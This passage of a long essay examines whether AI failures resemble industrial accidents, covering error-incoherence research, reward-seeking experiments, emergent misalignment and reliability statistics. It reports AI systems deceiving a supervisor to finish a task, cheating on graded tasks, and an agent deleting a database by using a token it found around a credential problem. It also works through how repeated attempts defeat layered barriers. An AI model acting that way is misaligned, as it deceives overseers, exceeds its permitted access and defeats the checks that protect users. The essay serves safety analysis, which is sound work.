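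Three years later Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was part of a team that measured the errors of real models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose somebody weighs a 100-gram weight many times on a kitchen scale. A scale that always shows 103 grams has a bias of 3 and no variance. A scale that shows 97 and 103 equally often has no bias, because its readings average 100, but it has a variance of 9. The average squared error is 9 for both scales. The owner of the biased scale can subtract 3 grams from every reading, while the owner of the erratic one has to weigh things several times and take the average.

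For an AI model, the repeated weighings are repeated attempts at the same task. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The biased scale scores 0 and the erratic one scores 1. The score describes what the errors are like, not how frequent they are, so a model that fails once in a million attempts can score higher than one that fails half the time. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment and variance with industrial accidents, so a high score is supposed to mean that a model's failures resemble accidents.

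### Thirty attempts at each task

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family of open models. These are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The team did the research in summer 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since.

The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. The researchers had each model answer every question 30 times, three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before the question. They ran 30 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in a version of SWE-bench, where a model has to repair real software, and scored each attempt by which of the software's tests it passed. They also collected 30 answers to each of a set of safety questions,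 such as whether the model would accept being switched off.

They then sorted the questions by how long the models had reasoned about them. Error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer, for every model and every kind of task. On SWE-bench, it also rose with the number of actions a model took. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues call the link with length their most robust finding.

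The link between longer reasoning and incoherence is still only an association. The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues that the experiments don't determine the paper's conclusion. Hard questions take longer and also lead to more guessing, so difficulty alone could produce the pattern. The paper partly answers this by splitting the attempts at each question into those with longer and those with shorter reasoning than usual. Accuracy was nearly the same in both halves, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. Difficulty can't explain that, because the questions were identical. But a model may reason for longer because it has already made a mistake, in which case the length is a symptom. When the researchers instead gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved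 and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Later work on agents suggests why long tasks produce erratic failures. If an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps, it completes the task in about 37 per cent of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰), and chance determines which attempts fail. In practice the steps aren't independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after an agent departs from the usual sequence of commands, its next command is about 23 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. In a large set of recorded runs, agents rarely caught their own errors.

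*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found the same gradual drift in 11 families of leading models. An agent's route varied a lot between attempts at tasks it sometimes completed, but on tasks it always failed, it consistently took a wrong route. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) found similar consistency when GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.5 and other models had to follow a path through an image and list eight colours in order, three times per image. When two attempts at an image both failed, they gave exactly the same wrong list in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model. So models seem to fail erratically on long tasks that are just within their ability, but where they lack the ability, they often fail the same way each time, as a badly designed machine does.

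### Larger models

The hot mess theory is about intelligence, though, and the results on that are mixed. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU. As the models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but rose on the hardest group. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise. In the most detailed critique of the paper, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the LessWrong user RobertM points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth.

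The researchers also trained toy models with about 47,000 to 5 million weights. The task was to find the lowest point of a mathematical bowl in four dimensions. A simple program generated 20,000 descents, and the models learned to predict the program's next step from the current position. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models did better, and the systematic part of the error shrank much faster than the scattered part as the models grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

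RobertM objects that the small models missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were disposed to go somewhere else. That seems right, since nobody would call a model misaligned for getting stuck halfway down a bowl. The toy models also had no randomness in their output, so their scatter was between different starting points, whereas the GPQA figures measure scatter between repeated attempts at one question.

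Sohl-Dickstein replied under the critique that two of three settings showed a clear positive link between intelligence and the incoherence of errors. But those two are the toy models and his own 2023 survey, so the count is weaker evidence than it sounds. His more cautious conclusion, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent, fits the data better.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, later re-analysed the paper's raw data. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, they tried four other measures, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families. They traced the difference to how the original score is calculated. For a set of multiple-choice questions, it is roughly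 the number of attempts that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong attempts.

In an invented example, two models each make 20 attempts at each of 100 questions. The small model always gives the same wrong answer to 60 questions and slips on 4 of its 20 attempts at each of the other 40. Slips make up 160 of its 1,360 errors, so its error-incoherence is 0.12. The large model is always wrong on only 10 questions and slips on 1 of its 20 attempts at each of the other 90. Slips make up 90 of its 290 errors, so its error-incoherence is 0.31. The large model is more accurate and varies less, yet its error-incoherence is more than twice as high.

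Hägele and colleagues could reply that they set out to measure the composition of errors, which does change in this example. Larger models make fewer consistent errors, so slips are a larger share of the total. This slightly strengthens the comparison with accidents, because a skilled operator's mistakes are also mostly slips. It does not support the stronger claim that intelligence makes behaviour more erratic.

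Graham and colleagues also tested newer models. They wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had a clear answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers, and asked each of 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic every question 20 times. A judging model then grouped the answers into incompatible positions. On average, a model's answers to a question fell into only about 1.06 positions. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and they switched reasoning off for most of the models that have it, so the result isn't evidence about long tasks. But it suggests that some of the variation in other tests has causes other than incoherence. Even a perfectly consistent person may answer differently on different days if a question is ambiguous or the answer doesn't matter to them.

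### The same harm in one run out of a hundred

Whatever the trends, a high score only matters for the machine analogy if variance really indicates an accident. The definition itself casts doubt on that. Suppose a model gives the right result except that, with probability p, it gives one particular wrong result. Write the right result as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1). The squared distance between them is 1² + 1² = 2, so the average error is 2p. The model's average result is (1 − p, p), which differs from the right result by p in each place, so

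bias² = p² + p² = 2p².

The variance is what remains, 2p − 2p², and therefore

error-incoherence = (2p − 2p²) / 2p = 1 − p.

A model that commits the same harmful act in 1 per cent of its runs scores 0.99. If the wrong results are instead spread equally over m kinds, the score is 1 − p(1 + 1/m)/2, where p is the proportion of runs that go wrong. The table compares a single repeated harm with a hundred different ones.

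| Share of runs that go wrong | The same harm every time | A hundred different harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

The two patterns score very differently when a model always fails, but almost the same when it rarely fails. Developers release models that rarely do serious harm in any given situation, so the score is least informative in the cases that matter most. The logarithmic version that the paper uses for multiple-choice questions is even cruder. When Graham and colleagues ran made-up answers through the paper's code, a model that was right 8 times out of 9 scored 1.000, and one that gave the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 scored 0.125.

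Imagine a coding agent that deletes a live database in 1 per cent of its runs. It scores 0.99 whether it deletes the database by blunder or as part of a competent plan to destroy the data. Whether a system causes harm deliberately depends on what it would do if the action no longer led to the harm, and counting how often the harm occurs can't show that.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because many of the worst accidents with machines come from consistent faults. The Mars Polar Lander's software was perfectly consistent, so its error-incoherence was 0, but the crash was plainly an accident. The crew at Three Mile Island followed their training, and another crew with the same training might well have made the same mistake.

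The same rate of misbehaviour can be described as consistent or as incoherent. *AM-Bench* (2026) put ten leading models into staged situations, some of which threatened their goals or their continued operation. DeepSeek-R1 misbehaved in 33 per cent of cases on average and Grok 4.20 in 36 per cent, which the study calls "consistent misalignment". If a model took the same harmful action in 36 per cent of its attempts at one scenario, its error-incoherence there would be 0.64, meaning that most of its error would count as variance.

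It would help to record how an agent reached each result as well as the result itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures separately whether repeated runs end alike and whether they take similar steps. An agent that keeps reaching the same harmful result by different routes is probably pursuing it, since a system with a goal tries another route when its first is blocked. An agent that repeats the same steps whatever the result is more like a faulty machine, such as a press with a bent linkage.

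### Averaging the answers

Error-incoherence is more useful for choosing safeguards, because combining several attempts reduces variance, as with the erratic kitchen scale, but does not reduce bias. Hägele and colleagues checked this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same.

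For actions, a company could use a vote in place of an average. Suppose an agent proposes the same harmful command in 1 per cent of its attempts, and the company runs it three times and carries out only what at least two attempts agree on. The harmful command then wins with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 times in 10,000. That is a large gain, and it resembles what the second guard did for the press. In this narrow sense, erratic failures really are more manageable with ordinary safety engineering. But the gain depends on the harmful command being rare in the situation at hand. If some unusual combination of files and instructions makes the agent propose it in 60 per cent of attempts, voting raises the figure to about 65 per cent. An average taken over many situations can hide this.

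Hägele and colleagues accept that averaging several attempts may be impractical for agents whose actions are irreversible, because picking the most common outcome afterwards can't restore a deleted database. A company can still compare three proposed commands before running any of them, though on a task with hundreds of steps this triples the cost and may slow the agent down.

### The dispute over "coherence"

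When the paper appeared in February 2026, much of the argument on LessWrong was about its vocabulary. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused and ineffective. RobertM argued that the paper defined incoherence as a share of error and then drew conclusions that relied on the ordinary meaning. He wrote that a rock is extremely "coherent" by the paper's definition, and that a superintelligence that dominated humanity could count as less coherent than people.

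The researchers conceded part of this. One of them wrote in the comments that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, distinguishing it from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single run are related. The team changed the paper's term to "error-incoherence", and Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper. The revised post describes the results as "a piece of evidence", rather than "evidence", that future failures may look more like industrial accidents.

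RobertM imagined a powerful model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of only 0.000001, and asked why anyone should find that reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein answered that people would be in a much better position with such a model, because any unwanted goal it pursued would change over time and differ between copies. This is a good reply about schemes that take months or need many copies to cooperate, but a poor one about harm that a single run can do, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

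They also disagreed about whether models are naturally bad at pursuing goals. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model is a system that moves from state to state, and that very few such systems act as if they were optimising anything. RobertM replied, using an argument generated by Claude, that very few such systems produce grammatical English either, yet training achieves it. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, since developers have to work hard for every useful property. The exchange doesn't settle whether training will first produce reliable pursuit of goals or the right goals. AI companies are certainly working hard on reliability, because customers want agents that can complete long tasks.

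The most important disagreement is about extrapolation. Sohl-Dickstein trusts measured trends more than thought experiments, because trends in the overall error of small AI systems have often continued in much larger ones. RobertM thinks experiments on small models reveal almost nothing about superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein's general point is sound, but extrapolation requires a stable trend. The trend with model size changes direction depending on how hard the questions are and which measure researchers use, so little can be extrapolated from it yet. The trend with reasoning length is steadier, and agents do take on longer tasks every year.

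### Three kinds of erratic failure

Even if most failures on long tasks are erratic, engineers need to know what causes them. Another contributor to LessWrong argues that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of something it handled correctly earlier, such as an instruction crowded out by thousands of words of later work. It may never look for information it could have found with one command or question. Or it may have everything it needs and still act badly, because its training left it with poor priorities for that situation.

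The PocketOS agent seems to have failed in more than one of these ways. It guessed when it could have checked, and it broke a written rule, perhaps because the rule no longer had enough influence on its behaviour or never did.

The contributor suggests that researchers could distinguish these causes by taking recorded failures and repeating the crucial step with the relevant information placed directly before it. If the agent now acts correctly, it had lost track of that information. They could then give the agent an explicit chance to ask for more information, which would identify the cases where it had failed to look. Failures that persist after both changes would point to bad priorities. The contributor expects lost information to explain most failures and bad priorities to be the rarest cause, but has not run the test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a result that counts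 against the simplest version of the lost-information explanation. In Vending-Bench, where models run a simulated vending-machine business, every model had runs that broke down, but the breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up.

The distinction between lapses and bad priorities matters for the machine analogy. Forgetting an instruction and failing to check a gauge are familiar causes of industrial accidents, and the usual remedies, such as checklists and confirmation steps, might work for AI too. Bad priorities are closer to misalignment, even if they affect only a few runs in a hundred.

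### When training rewards the wrong thing

Hägele and colleagues qualify their prediction by dividing bias into two parts. The first is the average gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded. The second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They expect variance and the first gap to shrink as models become more capable, and they worry that the second would then dominate.

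For example, suppose the manufacturer calibrates the kitchen scale with a weight labelled 100 grams that weighs 97. If the scale is crude, its scattered readings make the calibration error hard to notice. If it is precise, it shows 100 for a 97-gram weight every time. Better engineering has removed the variance but left the calibration error, which is now easy to see. Similarly, if a coding agent earned full marks in training by rewriting failing tests, a more capable version may do so more reliably, and its error-incoherence will then approach 0.

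The team believes that its tasks had no serious problem of this kind, because multiple-choice answers and software tests have well-defined targets. Its results therefore describe how models fail when the goal is sound. The team recommends more research on reward hacking and badly chosen training goals for cases where developers can't state the goal so precisely, such as being helpful or writing good software. It writes in the blog post that consistent pursuit of poorly chosen goals "remains a problem", which is a considerable exception to the view that AI will fail by accident, as ordinary machines do.

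## The view that learning systems break the analogy

People worried about machines pursuing badly chosen goals long before language models existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in Science, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that learning machines can outgrow their designers' understanding and do harm by following orders too literally. He imagined a machine that learns strategy by playing war games. If the rules for scoring a victory don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. He compared it with the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because the broom, which is working properly, keeps carrying it.

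Four months later Science printed a reply by Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM who had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he did. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History quotes. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. The machine produces only what somebody put in, apart from "an infrequent case of malfunctioning". On this view, if a machine does harm that nobody intended, either somebody programmed it wrongly or something broke, just as with an ordinary machine. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel later praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed, in contrast with the 1960 article.

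Samuel's description fitted his own program. He had chosen which features of the board it took into account, and it learned mainly how much each should count, so he could print out the result and read it. The description also fits a language model in a strict sense, since the weights follow from the training software and the data, but nobody can work out from these what a coding agent will do when its credentials don't match. Samuel's argument requires that people both put the behaviour into the machine and specify it in advance, and the people who train a language model do only the first.

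### Skill that survives the failure

When a machine breaks, it usually gets worse at its job. A press with bent linkages can injure somebody, but it can't do anything it couldn't do before. Some broken machines, such as a lorry with a stuck accelerator, keep their full power, but the lorry doesn't steer itself round barriers. A trained system can have the wrong aim and keep all its skills, including the ability to get round obstacles.

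Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the starkest case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights but not what the finished weights do, and a system that behaves well in training may have goals its developers didn't intend. They expect such a system, if superintelligent, to kill everyone, largely as a side effect of using the world's resources for its own ends. This would resemble an industrial accident in that it involved no malice, but the system would be working extremely well.

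Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Chernobyl and failed space probes, mainly as evidence that engineers lose control even of machines they understand. Their prediction of extinction also requires several further steps, above all an AI far more capable than people. Researchers can use existing systems to check the narrower claim that an AI can skilfully pursue an aim its designers did not intend.

### A coin at the end of the level

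Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022) in which an agent learned to play a simple video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, and Højmark and colleagues say the agent learned to run rightward rather than to seek the coin. When Langosco's team put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, clearing the obstacles as skilfully as before.

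This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's skills carry over to a new situation but the aim it learned turns out to differ from the intended one. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct. The developers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But running right earned the same reward in every training level, so the score could not distinguish between the two aims. An inspector checking the code and the reward would have found no mistake.

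A safety engineer might fairly answer that the mistake was in the choice of training levels. The usual remedy is to add cases in which the two aims lead to different actions, here by moving the coin, but it is hard to think of those cases beforehand. Højmark and colleagues also mention a program for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. Presumably nobody had listed this among the ways such a program could fail. As with Epic's sepsis tool, engineers could deal with the flaw only after somebody had found it.

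### Narrow training, broad changes

Designers keep a machine's parts separate partly so that repairing one part won't affect the others. A fitter who replaces the brake on a press doesn't expect the control panel to behave differently. A language model uses the same weights for every task, so training it on one task can change how it does all the others.

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained models that had behaved well to write code with hidden security holes. When users then asked about other things, a trained model told a bored user to try taking expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure, according to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. After training on 6,000 examples of code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave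 answers of this sort about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions.

The effect depends on the training context. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, a model could learn to write it without producing malicious output elsewhere. In a follow-up experiment, some of the same researchers trained a model to give birds their nineteenth-century names, and its answers began to include nineteenth-century opinions, such as that a woman's place is in the home.

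Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas they were trained in, and the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. Machines have no counterpart to this either, since oiling one bearing does not improve all the others.

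But researchers can't yet predict how far a change will spread. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training on open cheating led models to misbehave on quite different prompts. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to complete honestly. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model cheated readily on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on others. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its surroundings.

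The same post describes a theory by the LessWrong user nostalgebraist, who distinguishes reflexes from goal-seeking. A reflex is something a model does without reasoning, such as writing in a clickbait style however often the user objects. He suspects that reflexes carry over from training into everyday use, while elaborate plans, such as the one behind the attack on Hugging Face, mostly stay confined to situations that resemble the training. If so, the machine analogy would fit an assistant's daily work better than it fits the laboratory, because an unwanted reflex resembles a sticking switch. This is a hypothesis, based mainly on his own experience with two models.

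The practical problem is repair, because further training that corrects one behaviour may change another that the developers weren't looking at. A maintenance team that changes a brake tests the brake and whatever connects to it, but a team that retrains a model has no comparable list of what to test again.

### Following the grader

In Qi's experiment, the model behaved differently depending on whether it expected to be graded. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, set out to measure that kind of dependence. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour follows what it has learned about its grader's preferences. This is usually hidden from outside observers, because a reward-seeking model and an honest one do the same thing as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

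The team therefore tested cases where the two differed. They generated thousands of fictitious documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, and trained two copies of a model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each style appeared. If the grader's preferences didn't influence a model, it would follow the leadership's preferences or neither.

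The experiments included a second party because earlier versions had a flaw. A model that reads only that graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please users. Making the grader's preferences conflict with the second party's rules out that explanation.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The measurement identified the right party in nearly every case. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version and to the original model's bias towards the grader.

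They then tested four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a fictitious European law. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on some evaluations, but results were mixed on others, including one that used realistic programming exercises.

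The most worrying experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
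| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues use odds instead of percentages for their main comparisons, because a rate close to 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further. At 87 per cent the odds of breaking the promise are 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7 to 1, and at 9 per cent they are about 0.1 to 1. The documents therefore changed the odds for the late checkpoint by a factor of about 68, compared with about 2 for the early one.

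The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it had seen any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty had a much larger effect. The model then usually kept its promise, so it was evidently able to. A press's safety does not depend on what it has learned about how it will be scored. An engineer who inspected this model under a grader that rewarded honesty would have seen it behave much better than it did when the grader rewarded finishing the task.

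It is still unclear how general this effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find it when trying to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this type of training. Olmo may have had too little of the training, or the effect may depend on the details of one company's methods. Højmark and colleagues also compared original models with versions that others had trained to cheat. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

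### Habits that training selects

A worn part doesn't spread through a factory because presses with worn parts stamp more metal. Something like that can happen in training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses it with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait becomes more common from one generation to the next. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

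Suppose a model skips a safety check in 20 per cent of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they finish before a deadline, and the others succeed 50 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52. The covariance between skipping the check and reward is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.016. The share of attempts that skip the check therefore rises by 0.016/0.52, or about 3 percentage points, in one round. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches about 61 per cent after ten rounds.

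The figures are invented, and the sum simplifies training by copying attempts in proportion to their reward, whereas real training adjusts weights. But nobody in the example rewards skipping the check. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports the same pattern in a very small simulated learner whose reward depended only on how good its actions were. Traits became more common when they accompanied good actions and rarer when they accompanied bad ones. A trait that appeared in none of the attempts couldn't spread.

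In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a related framework for describing in numbers the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely more on following the grader as training continues, because it is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. If a company spreads 10,000 practice attempts over 1,000 tasks instead of using them all on one, the model gets only ten attempts at each task, which is too few to learn much that is peculiar to it. But working out what the grader checks is useful in every task, so the model still gets 10,000 attempts' worth of practice at that.

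Varied training is the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation. Moving the coin around, for example, teaches an agent to look for coins. Højmark and colleagues point out that variety may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also gets full marks on the new tasks. But honesty is useful across many tasks too, and if graders reward it consistently, varied training might strengthen honesty instead of reward-seeking.

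### Chance and search

A model with an unintended aim is more dangerous than a faulty switch mainly because it can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in some barrier, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula that gave the risk of a normal accident over many years. If people or faulty parts run into the barrier by accident ten times a year, the probability of a breach in a year is

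1 − 0.9999¹⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent. If an agent makes 10,000 attempts in the same year, the probability is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent. The barrier is equally good in both cases.

Real attempts are seldom independent, and assuming that they are can make the estimated risk too high or too low. If one of 10,000 possible actions opens the barrier, an agent that tries each of them once is certain to succeed. But the figure of 1 in 10,000 might instead mean that one barrier in 10,000 has a gap that anyone would find, and that the rest have none. Repeated attempts then leave the risk for any one barrier at 0.01 per cent. An engineer who knows only that breaches are rare can't tell which case applies.

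One success also makes the next one much easier. An operator whose knee accidentally hits a button has not discovered a method, but a gap in software stays open until somebody closes it, and a command that worked once will normally work again. The first breach may take an agent 10,000 attempts and the second only one. If that agent passes the command on, another agent may not have to search for it at all.

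The same property weakens the calculation for the press with two guards. That calculation multiplied their failure rates because both guards had to fail while the hand was in the machine. An agent may be able to get through one barrier, keep the password it found there, and then start on the next. The table uses the same chance of 1 in 10,000 for every barrier.

| Arrangement | 10 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
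|---|---|---|
| One barrier | 0.1% | 63% |
| Two barriers that must fail in the same attempt | 0.00001% | 0.01% |
| Two barriers tackled one after the other, with this many attempts at each | 0.0001% | 40% |

A second barrier greatly reduces the risk of an accident, whether both barriers have to fail at once or can fail one after the other. Against an agent that makes 10,000 attempts, it makes a breach more than 6,000 times less likely if both have to fail at once, but only about a third less likely if the agent can keep its progress after getting past one barrier.

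### Persistence without intent

Defenders of the machine analogy can reply that persistence does not show intent. Water behind a dam presses on every crack without intending to escape, and an agent that tries one command after another to finish a task may likewise cause harm without intending it. If the test is whether the system would have acted the same way had no harm resulted, the deletion at PocketOS remains an accident, even though the agent had looked for a way around its credential problem.

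The broken promises are different. In one example from the late o3 checkpoint, the model described its plan as "explicit deception" in its written reasoning before it made the promise. It deceived the supervisor to finish the task, so by the same test it acted deliberately, and the machine analogy was never meant to cover that. Cases like this show that some harmful conduct by AI systems isn't accidental, but not that safety engineers would handle the accidental part badly. Still, the same training seems to produce both kinds of conduct, and it will often be unclear to investigators which kind they are looking at.

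Researchers who study such models closely think most of their current behaviour falls between a mistake and a deliberate scheme. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls current misalignment "somewhat incoherent" but says it increasingly resembles an effort to score well in training and evaluation. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research doubts that recent incidents involved models with coherent long-term plans, and thinks the models mostly seek reward. He adds that a model with a real long-term objective could look exactly the same from the outside.

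Developers can also reduce the tendency. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan tested leading models in 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. Models from several other companies cheated at least 10 per cent of the time. The lower rates make cheating look like an ordinary quality problem that developers are solving, but Gray Swan warns that agents meet such chances many times a day. At 0.8 per cent, an agent with 50 independent chances a day would cheat at least once on about a third of days (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33).

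Engineers have long designed for users who work against the safeguards. Press operators tie down buttons and prop gates open to work faster, so designers ask who would want to defeat a guard and how. Makers of bear-resistant bins test them on captive bears. A thief who guesses a four-digit PIN is right 1 time in 10,000, the same odds as for the barrier above. Most banks block the card after a few wrong guesses instead of requiring longer PINs. With three guesses, the thief's chance is only 0.03 per cent.

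A company can do the same with an agent by suspending it after a few refused commands and calling a person. This works well if the barrier can detect an attempt. A wrong PIN is unmistakable, but an agent searching files for a token looks much like one searching them for a bug. PocketOS's agent also needed only one command once it had found the token.

Much of machine safety still applies despite this objection. The advice to remove hazards first becomes stronger, because if an action is impossible, p is zero however many attempts are made. An agent with a token that can manage only web domains can't use it to delete a database, however long it searches. Leveson assumes that a controller will at some point issue any command available to it, which also fits a persistent agent well. Guards remain useful if engineers rate them by how long they withstand a search, as with the bears, and arrange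 them so that progress against one doesn't help against the next.

Failure rates carry over least well from ordinary machines to learning systems. A light curtain's record helps predict how it will perform because hands enter presses in much the same way from year to year. The demands on a software barrier depend on the agent behind it, and new models come out every few months. A more capable model may try to get past the barrier more often and choose its attempts better.

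## Can failure rates be known before use?

The maker of a light curtain can measure its failure rate in tests and in service, but critics of the machine analogy say that nobody can measure an AI model's failure rate before people start using it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, largely agree. They write that mature safety-critical industries often hold systems to measurable reliability thresholds, but that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Part of the difficulty is that rare failures are hard to measure in any system, not only AI.

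### What a clean record proves

Suppose a device has run n times without failing, and each run has the same unknown probability p of failure, independently of the others. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers ask how high p could be before a clean record became surprising, and by convention they call a result surprising if its probability is below 5 per cent. The upper limit is the p that satisfies

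(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the failure rate of a device that has not yet failed. If a light curtain has stopped a press on 3,000 demands in a row, its owner can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

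For short records, the exact equation is better. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies it to a rule that lets an AI agent act unsupervised after ten clean runs, and finds that ten clean runs can't exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that a learned controller needs 45 clean runs to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is below 5 per cent. The total rises to 77 runs if one of them fails and 105 if two do.

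Civil aviation requires far lower rates: less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this for one system would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years with a single copy. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

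### Software that never wears out

Engineers can estimate a hardware system's failure rate without a long wait by combining the measured failure rates of its parts. Two papers published in 1993 explained why this doesn't work for software.

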